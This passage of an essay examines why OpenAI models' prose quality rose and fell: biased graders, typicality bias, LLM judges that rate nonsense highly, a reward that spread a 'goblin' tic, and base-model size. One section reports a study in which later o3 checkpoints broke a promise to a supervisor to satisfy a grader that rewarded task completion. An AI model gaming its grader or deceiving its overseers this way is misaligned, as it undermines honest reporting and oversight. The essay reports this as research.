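where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the grader's scores for the two drafts. If the grader puts A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it puts B one point ahead, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way.

The rater never explains the choice, so the grader learns whatever distinguishes winners from losers, including traits that have little to do with quality. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built graders for fiction from pairs of stories on a Reddit forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the winner. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the pairs. A grader trained without correcting for this strongly favored the longer story in most cases. They fixed this bias by discarding pairs until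 longer and shorter stories won equally often.

Their best grader matched the choices of Reddit's voters on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge, matched them on 73%. Having one type of grader write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, although this helps graders in mathematics and coding.

A harder test was whether the grader could choose among stories written by a language model, as it would have to in training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their grader picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 people compared these pairs, they preferred the story the grader had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. Differences in taste probably explain some of the disagreement, but this is still a weak result for a comparison between the top and bottom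 of 64.

Choosing the story with the highest score also selects for the grader's mistakes. If half of the variation in scores reflects quality and half is error, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average story is error. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and error's share can grow because a model can add length or another metaphor much more easily than it can improve a story's content.

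### Raters who prefer the familiar

Even a grader that predicted people's choices perfectly could make prose more uniform, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Their name for this is typicality bias, and they describe the score that an answer $y$ to a request $x$ receives as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

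Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $p_0$ is the probability the base model gave it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A high $p_0$ means the wording is typical of the text the base model learned from.

Training then maximises this score minus the KL penalty from the example of terse and fluent code, with strength $\beta$. The best possible result under those rules is

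$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises their starting probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them to add up to one. Any bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already most common.

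Suppose the base model has three equally good ways to open the letter. It writes "I am writing to inform you that the boiler has failed" 50% of the time, "The boiler failed on Monday" 30% of the time, and "We have had no hot water since Monday" 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. If the developer halves the penalty $\beta$ to let the model improve faster at other things, the power rises to 5 and the stock opening appears 92% of the time, even though no rater said the other two were bad.

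To measure the bias, the researchers used a public collection of answers that raters had marked for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness mark. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The more typical answer may also have been better in other ways, such as clarity, in which case the raters were partly right to prefer it.

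*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that preference training can reduce variety, but finds that some models on some tasks are too varied compared with the text they should match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes low variety to training models to follow instructions. When the right behaviour was to choose evenly among several options, the models it tested gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

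A tic can also come directly from training examples, without any grader. Many models' stories feature a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno traced that habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

Whatever the cause, models still seem able to write much of the less typical output. Zhang and colleagues show a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it writes five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, this kind of request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. The probabilities may not matter, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) got similar results by asking for all the answers at once.

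Typicality bias would help explain why people called GPT-5.2 robotic and corporate, but not why people often complained that GPT-5's fiction was showy.

### Nonsense that language models rate highly

Language models that replace people as graders have their own weaknesses. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of literary judgement, lists several, including preferences for longer answers, for the judge's own writing, and for answers in a particular position in the pair. *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that creativity ratings from GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched people's ratings poorly.

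The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes a test of how far such a judge could go wrong, run by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote them repeatedly, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, until little meaning was left. Then he asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate each version out of ten for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

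The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One extreme version that scored well included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Heilig had run a similar experiment in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. He concluded that OpenAI had optimised the model to write fiction that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. OpenAI did value figurative language. In its launch post, it praised a GPT-5 poem for striking metaphors such as "Kyoto's bell rolls evening down the hill" and called GPT-4o's version more predictable. But that line makes sense, and OpenAI's staff presumably chose it themselves.

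The experiments show what the models reward when they act as judges, but not whether OpenAI used such judges to train GPT-5 to write fiction. The company has not disclosed whether it did. The models could also have learned the same taste in pre-training, from reviews and essays that treat difficult prose as serious literature.

The post *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, on OpenAI's forum, instead blames the "light nonsense" in GPT-5's stories on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Setting it to zero on the chat version fixed most of the problem for the user who wrote the post. Temperature could explain some odd sentences in the stories, but not why a model would give high marks to nonsense that Heilig showed it.

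Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, told AFP in a report carried by The Star that it wasn't clear to him that people were "so very different". *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* discusses a case that supports his doubt. Human judges gave a prize to a story for its "lyrical precision", although the essayist thought it was full of nonsensical metaphors and suspects that an AI wrote it. Heilig could answer Shevlin by asking a group of readers to rate the same sentences.

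Later runs of the test may also be harder to interpret. Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and adjusted the chatbot.

### The goblins

OpenAI has documented one case in which a reward for style produced a stylistic tic. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%, but they were not very alarmed.

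The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did.

The instruction to be playful explained part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI took answers to the same training tasks, some with the creature words and some without, and compared the scores each reward had given them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

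OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was playing Nerdy. But as the creatures became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from one setting to the other and that a feedback loop can then strengthen it. The reward favours a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and some of them end up as examples in later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

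OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

This is better evidence than Heilig's because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards. It also goes against the idea that prose suffers only when a company ignores it, since the goblins came from deliberate work on the model's voice. The tic spread to responses for people who had never chosen Nerdy, so rewards for style can have effects beyond the setting they were meant for.

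But overusing a word is a small fault. OpenAI wrote that one "little goblin" could be charming, and Arena's voters ranked GPT-5.1 far above GPT-5.2 for creative writing even though GPT-5.1 already overused the word. The case shows how a reward can make prose worse, but the faults people disliked in GPT-5.2, such as its lists and corporate tone, may have had other causes.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

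In OpenAI's account, the model produced more of whatever scored well, which didn't require it to know what a grader was. A model that had learned to work out what its grader rewarded could exploit the grader's weaknesses more systematically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy might learn that the grader liked one way of writing a loop in code and users liked another, while the second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks. The model was writing for the grader to the extent that the copies' behaviour followed what each had been told the grader liked.

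In coding tasks, the later versions were more likely than the earlier ones to do what the grader rewarded. In the clearest case, the model could finish a task by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

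Nobody has run this test on prose. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the tendency depends on the setting, and that a model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on what satisfies users in ordinary chat. A request for a letter to a landlord looks more like ordinary chat. But if the tendency did extend to writing, longer training would make a poor grader more harmful, because the model would get better at finding what the grader overrates.

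### Training on good writing

Developers can avoid the grader and train the model directly on prose that people admire. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tried this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

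In the second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, and the readers compared passages again. This is how often they chose the AI's passage:

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
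| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

(The paper gives the fine-tuned percentages directly. The others are approximate conversions from its odds ratios.)

In the first column, trained writers clearly preferred the human prose, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. A developer that collected preference ratings from general readers would therefore train its grader to favour the writing that experts liked less. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. It therefore matters a great deal whom a company pays to choose between drafts, and OpenAI hasn't said who did this for GPT-5.2.

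The results in the second column suggest that the model's ability wasn't the limit. GPT-4o was already an old model, yet fine-tuning it on an author's books was enough to make trained writers prefer its passages to those written by their peers. Fine-tuning also removed many of the usual signs of machine writing. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The trained writers had marked down the earlier passages partly for their clichés, but that effect disappeared after fine-tuning. The median cost was $81 per author.

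This fits an argument in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that developers add the familiar chatbot style almost entirely in post-training. The article argues that base models can write very well, but not reliably.

But making a general assistant write well is harder. Each fine-tuned model imitated one author for a page or so, and few people want an everyday letter in a novelist's style. The models were also trained on everything their authors wrote, which gave them an advantage over the human imitators in matching the style. Supervised fine-tuning was the method that damaged other skills in the Qwen experiments, so a company might need a separate model for prose, whereas Altman wanted one model that could do everything. Training on copyrighted books also raises legal problems, which prompted the study.

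Better graders are the other option, but the evidence for them is more modest. Correcting the training pairs helps, as the length problem on Reddit showed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies the same idea to other surface features by adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses, so that the grader stops rewarding that feature.

Experts can also edit a model's drafts, showing exactly which phrases they would change. Chakrabarty has collected such edits in other work. Fein and colleagues consider them well suited to revising style but not to judging whole stories.

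Another approach is to give a language model a rubric, a list of specific things to look for. For the letter, the list could include whether the first paragraph mentions the boiler, whether the landlord can tell what to do next, and whether the tone is polite. Those criteria cover most of what matters in a practical letter. Fiction is harder to grade this way because a model looking for vivid images and an original voice would probably give high marks to Heilig's nonsense.

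### What changed after GPT-4.5

The lack of a reliable grader can explain why GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5 only if something else also changed between the two models. No program could check prose in February 2025 either, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. OpenAI used human feedback to train that model, and people liked its writing.

GPT-5.2 may have written worse because it had more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it probably had less of this training, with less time for a grader's errors to build up. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI replaced some of its human raters with language models, which would be cheaper but would add the weaknesses that Heilig found. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because OpenAI hasn't published how much of GPT-5.2's training rewarded prose or what did the scoring.

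The evidence is firmer for a third candidate, the text by GPT-5 and older models in GPT-5.2's training data. If those models had picked up bad habits from their graders, GPT-5.2 could have learned the habits as examples of good writing, much as the goblins got into GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. But GPT-4.5 also trained on data derived from other models, and apparently benefited, so such data can help or harm, depending on what is in it.

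## The view that GPT-4.5 wrote better because it was larger

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 also had different base models. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 an unusually large and costly pre-training run, while GPT-5.2 was probably built on a cheaper base model. If people liked GPT-4.5's prose because the model was larger, OpenAI couldn't match it just by focusing more on writing. It would have to run a more expensive model for hundreds of millions of people, or find a cheaper way to build an equally good base model.

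### Size and price

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's parameter count. At launch, it called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it had scaled up both computing power and data. Kahn reports that outside experts estimated GPT-4.5 had up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Those experts had no access to either model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.2's size either, so outsiders can't say whether it was smaller than GPT-4.5, or by how much.

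The prices OpenAI charged developers are public. These are the standard rates per million tokens:

| Model | Text sent to the model | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |

A developer who generates 1,000 letters, each with 500 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of finished text, would pay $82.50 with GPT-4.5 and about $5 with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which OpenAI charges for as output, before each letter, the bill rises to about $33.

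Price is only a rough guide to size, because it also depends on hardware, competition and how much profit OpenAI wants. GPT-5.4's input price was double GPT-5.1's, even though Every reported that GPT-5.4 used the same pre-training as earlier GPT-5.x models. Still, the price gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 is so large that it is hard to explain unless GPT-4.5 cost far more to run.

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board. If they are right, OpenAI was trying to make a model that was better in general, and any improvement in prose that came from size was a by-product.

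### Why OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI was short of computing power for GPT-4.5 from the start. Altman said on launch day that the company had only enough capacity to offer it to developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI also warned developers in the launch post that it might not keep the model available to them for long.

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that it would end their access to the model on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it released the same day. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report reprinted by Ammon News, that GPT-4.1 offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas at a much lower cost. OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 "to prioritize building future models". Its stated reasons were cost and its plans for the computing power, and it didn't say that developers disliked the model.

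Some developers wanted to keep GPT-4.5. In an OpenAI forum thread about the shutdown, one wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their own benchmarks but was "far from 4.5-preview", and added, "I guess size matters". The developer didn't say in the post what the benchmarks measured.

VentureBeat reported that the July shutdown affected only developers and that individual subscribers could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August. Another user in the same thread complained that GPT-5 could not replace it, "particularly for text creation". OpenAI later restored GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT, then removed it permanently in June 2026.

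### How size could improve prose

Pre-training trains a model to lower its average penalty over all the text it sees, so a model with limited capacity learns common patterns first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could learn to guess slightly better what follows "I am writing to", which comes up once in 10,000 tokens, and save 0.1 points of penalty each time. It could also learn that a failing pilot light "gutters", which comes up once in ten million tokens. Raising that word's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would save $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 points, each time. Averaged over all tokens, the first improvement saves about 22 times as much as the second.

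The average savings per token are

$$\frac{0.1}{10^{4}} = 0.00001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4.6}{10^{7}} = 0.00000046$$

The stock phrase is worth about 22 times as much, even though the rare word saves far more each time it appears. A larger model has room for both. The same may be true of tone, such as the small differences in wording that separate a friendly reminder to a landlord from a threat. Good writing depends on many such distinctions, each of which matters in only a few sentences.

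GPT-4.5 was better at recalling rare facts than three other OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, OpenAI reported 62.5% for GPT-4.5, 47% for the reasoning model o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. But o3-mini scored about 50 points higher than GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics. Training a model to reason can evidently make it much better at mathematics without giving it the broad knowledge that GPT-4.5 had.

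A model that knows more facts doesn't necessarily write better, though, and OpenAI published no comparable test of tone. Its launch post linked the extra pre-training to "creative insights", but OpenAI attributed the model's nuance to post-training, so by its own account size explained only part of what people liked.

Early reviewers disagreed about whether GPT-4.5's prose was better. Tyler Cowen was among the most enthusiastic, and saw the model as an attempt to improve aesthetics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, called it "a nothing burger", though Kahn quotes him on its overall performance, not its writing.

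In a blind test on X, Andrej Karpathy posted unlabelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts, and voters preferred those by GPT-4, the older and presumably much smaller model, on four of them. Five prompts are too few to rank two models, and Arena's voters put GPT-4.5 first for creative writing soon afterwards. Casual readers may also have missed what more expert readers admired, as general readers did in the experiment with passages in the style of famous authors. But if GPT-4.5's size made its prose much better, most of Karpathy's voters didn't notice.

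### Whether GPT-5.2 had a weaker base model

OpenAI released some evidence on this in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods of improving AI draw on abilities that come from learning to predict a very large body of text. He published a measure of how well OpenAI's base models do this, called log-perplexity. It is the average of the same $-\log p$ penalty that a model minimises in pre-training, but on text held back from training, so a lower value means better prediction.

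The text was OpenAI's own code, so the measure isn't direct evidence about prose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted a trend to the data, excluding one internal model. Until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year. After that, log-perplexity fell by 0.156 a year and the probability rose by about 17% a year.

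GPT-4.5 had a stronger base model than GPT-5.2, at least for predicting code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

GPT-4.5 was probably better than GPT-5.2 at predicting prose too. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and miscellaneous writing, and found that scores on the three collections correlated strongly. He was responding to the objection that recent models do well on OpenAI's measure because they train on more code. If the objection is right, GPT-4.5's result is more impressive, since any extra code in GPT-5.2's training should have given GPT-5.2 an advantage.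 However, the models Ivanov tested came from other developers, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

A model that predicts prose well doesn't necessarily write well. A base model is trained to predict both clumsy emails and good essays, and post-training then determines which kind of writing the assistant produces. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division, in which pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

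Coding shows how much post-training can add. GPT-5.2's base model was worse than GPT-4.5's at predicting code, but the finished model scored more than twice as high on SWE-bench Verified. Ivanov found the same thing on a smaller scale among open models. When base models were equally strong, later releases gained 6.9 points a year on an index of general capability, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. If OpenAI could improve coding this much on a weaker base model, it could presumably have improved GPT-5.2's prose too.

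### What happened when the base model changed

A rough natural experiment is possible because OpenAI released several models that, by Every's account, shared one pre-training run. If the base model largely determines the quality of the prose, those models should write about equally well, and the prose should improve when the base does. The ranks here come from Arena's creative-writing list, at the high reasoning setting:

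| Change of model | Pre-training, going by Every | Expected change in prose | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Same | Little or none | Up 80 places |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Same | Little or none | Down 62 places |
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | Apparently the same | Little or none | OpenAI said the writing improved |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | New | Better, about level with GPT-4.5 | Every's favourite OpenAI model for writing since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o |

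The last row fits the explanation well. GPT-5.5's base model scored about the same as GPT-4.5's, and when Every's reviewers looked for an OpenAI model that had written as well, they mentioned GPT-4.5. LLM Stats describes GPT-5.5 as "meaningfully larger" than GPT-5.4. The price charged to developers for GPT-5.5's output is a fifth of GPT-4.5's, so by April 2026 OpenAI could offer a base model of about the same strength for much less.

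But other things changed at the same time. In January, Altman had promised better writing, which gave OpenAI a reason to work on it in post-training. GPT-5.5 also reasons at a medium setting by default, while GPT-5.4 did not reason by default. And the evidence comes from only one change of base model, judged by a single company's reviewers.

The explanation fits the first two rows less well. At the high setting, GPT-5.1 ranks only 12 places below GPT-4.5, while GPT-5 ranks 92 places below it. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the same base, OpenAI closed most of that gap through post-training, and much of it reopened with GPT-5.2. A shared base can't explain both the improvement in GPT-5.1 and the decline in GPT-5.2.

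Every doesn't explain how it knows which models shared their pre-training, and some evidence conflicts with its account. OpenAI said it had improved pre-training for GPT-5.2, and it denied in its European filing that the model was a modification of an earlier one. Mowshowitz also dates the recent improvement in OpenAI's base models to GPT-5.3, before the new pre-training that Every reported for GPT-5.5.

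These accounts could all be roughly right. A developer can improve an old base model's predictions by continuing to train it on newer text and code. The GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's data may also be the coding model that the company released under that number in February 2026, a month before GPT-5.3 Instant. If Instant had a stronger base, its better writing would support the size explanation; otherwise, OpenAI improved the writing by other means.

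### GPT-4o and other difficult cases

GPT-4o is the clearest evidence against size as the main cause. Its price was close to GPT-5.2's, yet Arena's voters rank its March 2025 version 53 places above GPT-5.2 (High) for creative writing. Some subscribers also asked for it back after GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to newer models. People can like a style for its warmth or familiarity, so these requests don't prove that GPT-4o wrote better, but they suggest that a model doesn't need to be as large as GPT-4.5 for people to like its writing.

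Chakrabarty's success in fine-tuning GPT-4o on authors' books suggests the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so researchers outside OpenAI couldn't repeat the experiment with GPT-4.5 to see how much a larger base model would add. OpenAI could run a better test by giving the base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 identical post-training and asking readers to compare their writing blind.

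A much stronger base model hasn't guaranteed clear writing either. Mowshowitz describes the pre-training improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap, but Willison (2026) noticed a few complaints in November that GPT-6.2 Astra's communication could be confusing. He quotes Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later it stopped and output a question that Browne had no way of understanding, about which of two internal video files a reviewer program should write to. A larger base model may well have contained more information about the game, but a clear question also had to account for what Browne didn't know.

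## Whether later OpenAI models write better

Altman said in January 2026 that future GPT-5.x models would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between March and July, and GPT-6 in September. Most of the evidence about their prose comes from reviewers who knew which model they were using, so it is weaker than the blind votes on the older models.

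### GPT-5.3 Instant and the mailman poems

GPT-5.3 Instant came out on 3 March, five weeks after the town hall, and replaced the version of GPT-5.2 that most ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI conceded that the old model's tone could feel "cringe", because the model could be overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about what people wanted or felt. It said the new model refused fewer harmless requests, moralised less and was "a stronger writing partner". OpenAI gave percentages for the improvement in factual accuracy, but illustrated the change in style only with pairs of answers from the two models.

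In one of OpenAI's comparisons, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by telling them they are not broken. GPT-5.3 Instant leaves that out, which OpenAI presented as the improvement. But the new answer still has the heading "You might not be the problem", and near the end it says the cause is usually "Not a personal failure".

The new answer is also far more broken up. GPT-5.2's has six numbered headings and 25 bullet points, while GPT-5.3's, which OpenAI presented as the better answer, has nine headings and 53 bullet points, or 62 in total. That is more than the 58 bullets and numbered points that Allie K. Miller complained in December about getting in reply to a simple question. OpenAI had evidently worked on the preaching, but this answer shows no sign that it had also worked on the lists.

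For creative writing, OpenAI asked both models for a short, emotional poem about a Philadelphia mailman making his last rounds on the day he retires. In GPT-5.2's poem, rowhouses blink awake and neighbours wave as if rehearsing a goodbye. At the last doorstep the man's hands tremble, "not from age, but from the tenderness of leaving".

GPT-5.3's poem is about a mailman who notices that his sack is light from the way the strap rests on his shoulder. He knows the stoop with the chipped blue rail. For forty years he has carried news of other people's births, their apologies and court summonses, and postcards of beaches he never saw. The poem ends with the lid of the last box closing with a sound like a door shutting, followed by a mailbox emoji.

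OpenAI called the second poem "more lived-in, specific, and structurally controlled" and thought the first relied slightly more on sentiment and abstraction. That seems fair. Few readers would have guessed the court summonses, whereas GPT-5.2's poem ends by explaining a feeling it could have left the reader to infer, using a version of the "not X but Y" construction. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3's ending doesn't explain the emotion is less convincing, since the poem describes the sound of the lid as "something gentle ending". The two poems also have a lot in common, including rowhouses and stoops, somebody waving, a light load, and a close look at the man's hands at the final stop.

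One pair shows that GPT-5.3 Instant could write the better poem, but not how often it would. Suppose the two models wrote equally well, and the new one clearly won one pair in ten by luck. If OpenAI's staff tried 30 prompts, the chance of finding at least one clear win to publish would be

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

Even if the new model were worse and clearly won only one pair in twenty, the chance would still be 79%. OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it tried, and it printed no poem by GPT-4.5, the model Altman had promised to beat. A poem is also a poor test of the clear thought that Altman reportedly meant by good writing.

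OpenAI did admit some limits. It said ChatGPT could still sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Reviewers liked GPT-5.4, which also came out in March, mostly for work other than writing. Every reported that the model won all the planning tests and wrote code that was easier to review than its predecessor's. The finished documents probably improved too. On GDPval, the test of professional work, GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, though prose is only part of what the test measures.

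None of this persuaded Katie Parrott, a staff writer at Every who co-wrote its review of GPT-5.4. She said in April that she hadn't used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had a new base model, on 23 April, and Parrott moved her writing to it that month. She told Every that it gave her more confidence in the structure of a piece than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did, because the ideas followed one another more cleanly and the drafts were easier to revise. She still noticed some "AI smell" in its over-smoothed transitions and overused constructions. Her colleague Mike Taylor found it less flashy than Opus but more natural, and trusted it more for ordinary consulting documents. Every also warned in its review that the model could still be bland.

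The progress in structure matters because users had disliked GPT-5.2's disconnected bullet points, and Parrott praised GPT-5.5 for connecting one idea to the next.

Every judged that, overall, GPT-5.5 wrote better than any OpenAI model it had used "since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o". That places it above GPT-5.2 but doesn't establish whether it wrote better or worse than GPT-4.5, or equally well. Reviewers who thought it clearly better than GPT-4.5 would probably have called it the best writer OpenAI had ever released, so the wording is slight evidence that they didn't think so.

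Matt Shumer, who had tested GPT-5.2 before its release, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.5 Pro, the slower and more expensive version. In *My GPT-5.5 Review* (Shumer, 2026), he called its writing "one of the biggest regressions". The model put each sentence on its own line, which made the writing feel choppy and unnatural. It also once included his private reasons for a document's wording in the document itself, which was meant for someone else.

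His complaint carries some weight because he had liked GPT-5.2 Pro for some writing tasks and had found ways to prompt GPT-5.2 to avoid bullet points. He couldn't find a prompt that worked reliably with GPT-5.5 Pro, so he stopped wanting to use it for writing and reported the problem to OpenAI.

OpenAI's testers disagreed with Shumer. They found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers significantly more comprehensive and better structured than GPT-5.4 Pro's. On GDPval, though, Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5's 84.9%, a difference that may have nothing to do with prose. Shumer published his review a week before the release, so OpenAI may have changed the model afterwards. Most likely, the ordinary GPT-5.5 wrote better than GPT-5.2, and the Pro version wrote worse, at least when Shumer tried it.

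### GPT-5.6 as a writer and as a collaborator

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three sizes of the model: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest. The publisher Every tested Sol on its own writing benchmark. Models get a packet of source material and, without further help, write pieces such as an article introduction or a promotional email. They also predict an editor's final changes. Sol came last of six. Parrott, who wrote the review, reported that Sol's prose was the hardest to read and that its editorial choices were the furthest from those in Every's published versions.

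Sol's introduction was far from the published version, and that seems to have been a fault here, though a good introduction could take a different approach. Every's article was about why its staff had automated so much and yet had more work than ever. Sol found that paradox but turned it into the familiar argument that automation makes companies more ambitious, and it left out the names, test results and reporting in the packet. When editing, it missed important changes and suggested others that were reasonable but unnecessary.

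Sol's wording was abstract, though its short sentences and compact paragraphs made the page look easy to read. Where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote "the machine takes the task", Sol wrote "the obvious effect is substitution". Sol ranked in the middle of the six models on Parrott's checks for canned transitions, false contrasts and stock vocabulary, so those weren't the problem.

Each of those phrases has five words. By the Flesch formula, Opus's scores about 100 and Sol's about 16, because Sol's has 11 syllables and Opus's has six. Here, at least, the formula picks up a real difficulty. (It is meant for longer passages, so the exact numbers don't mean much.)

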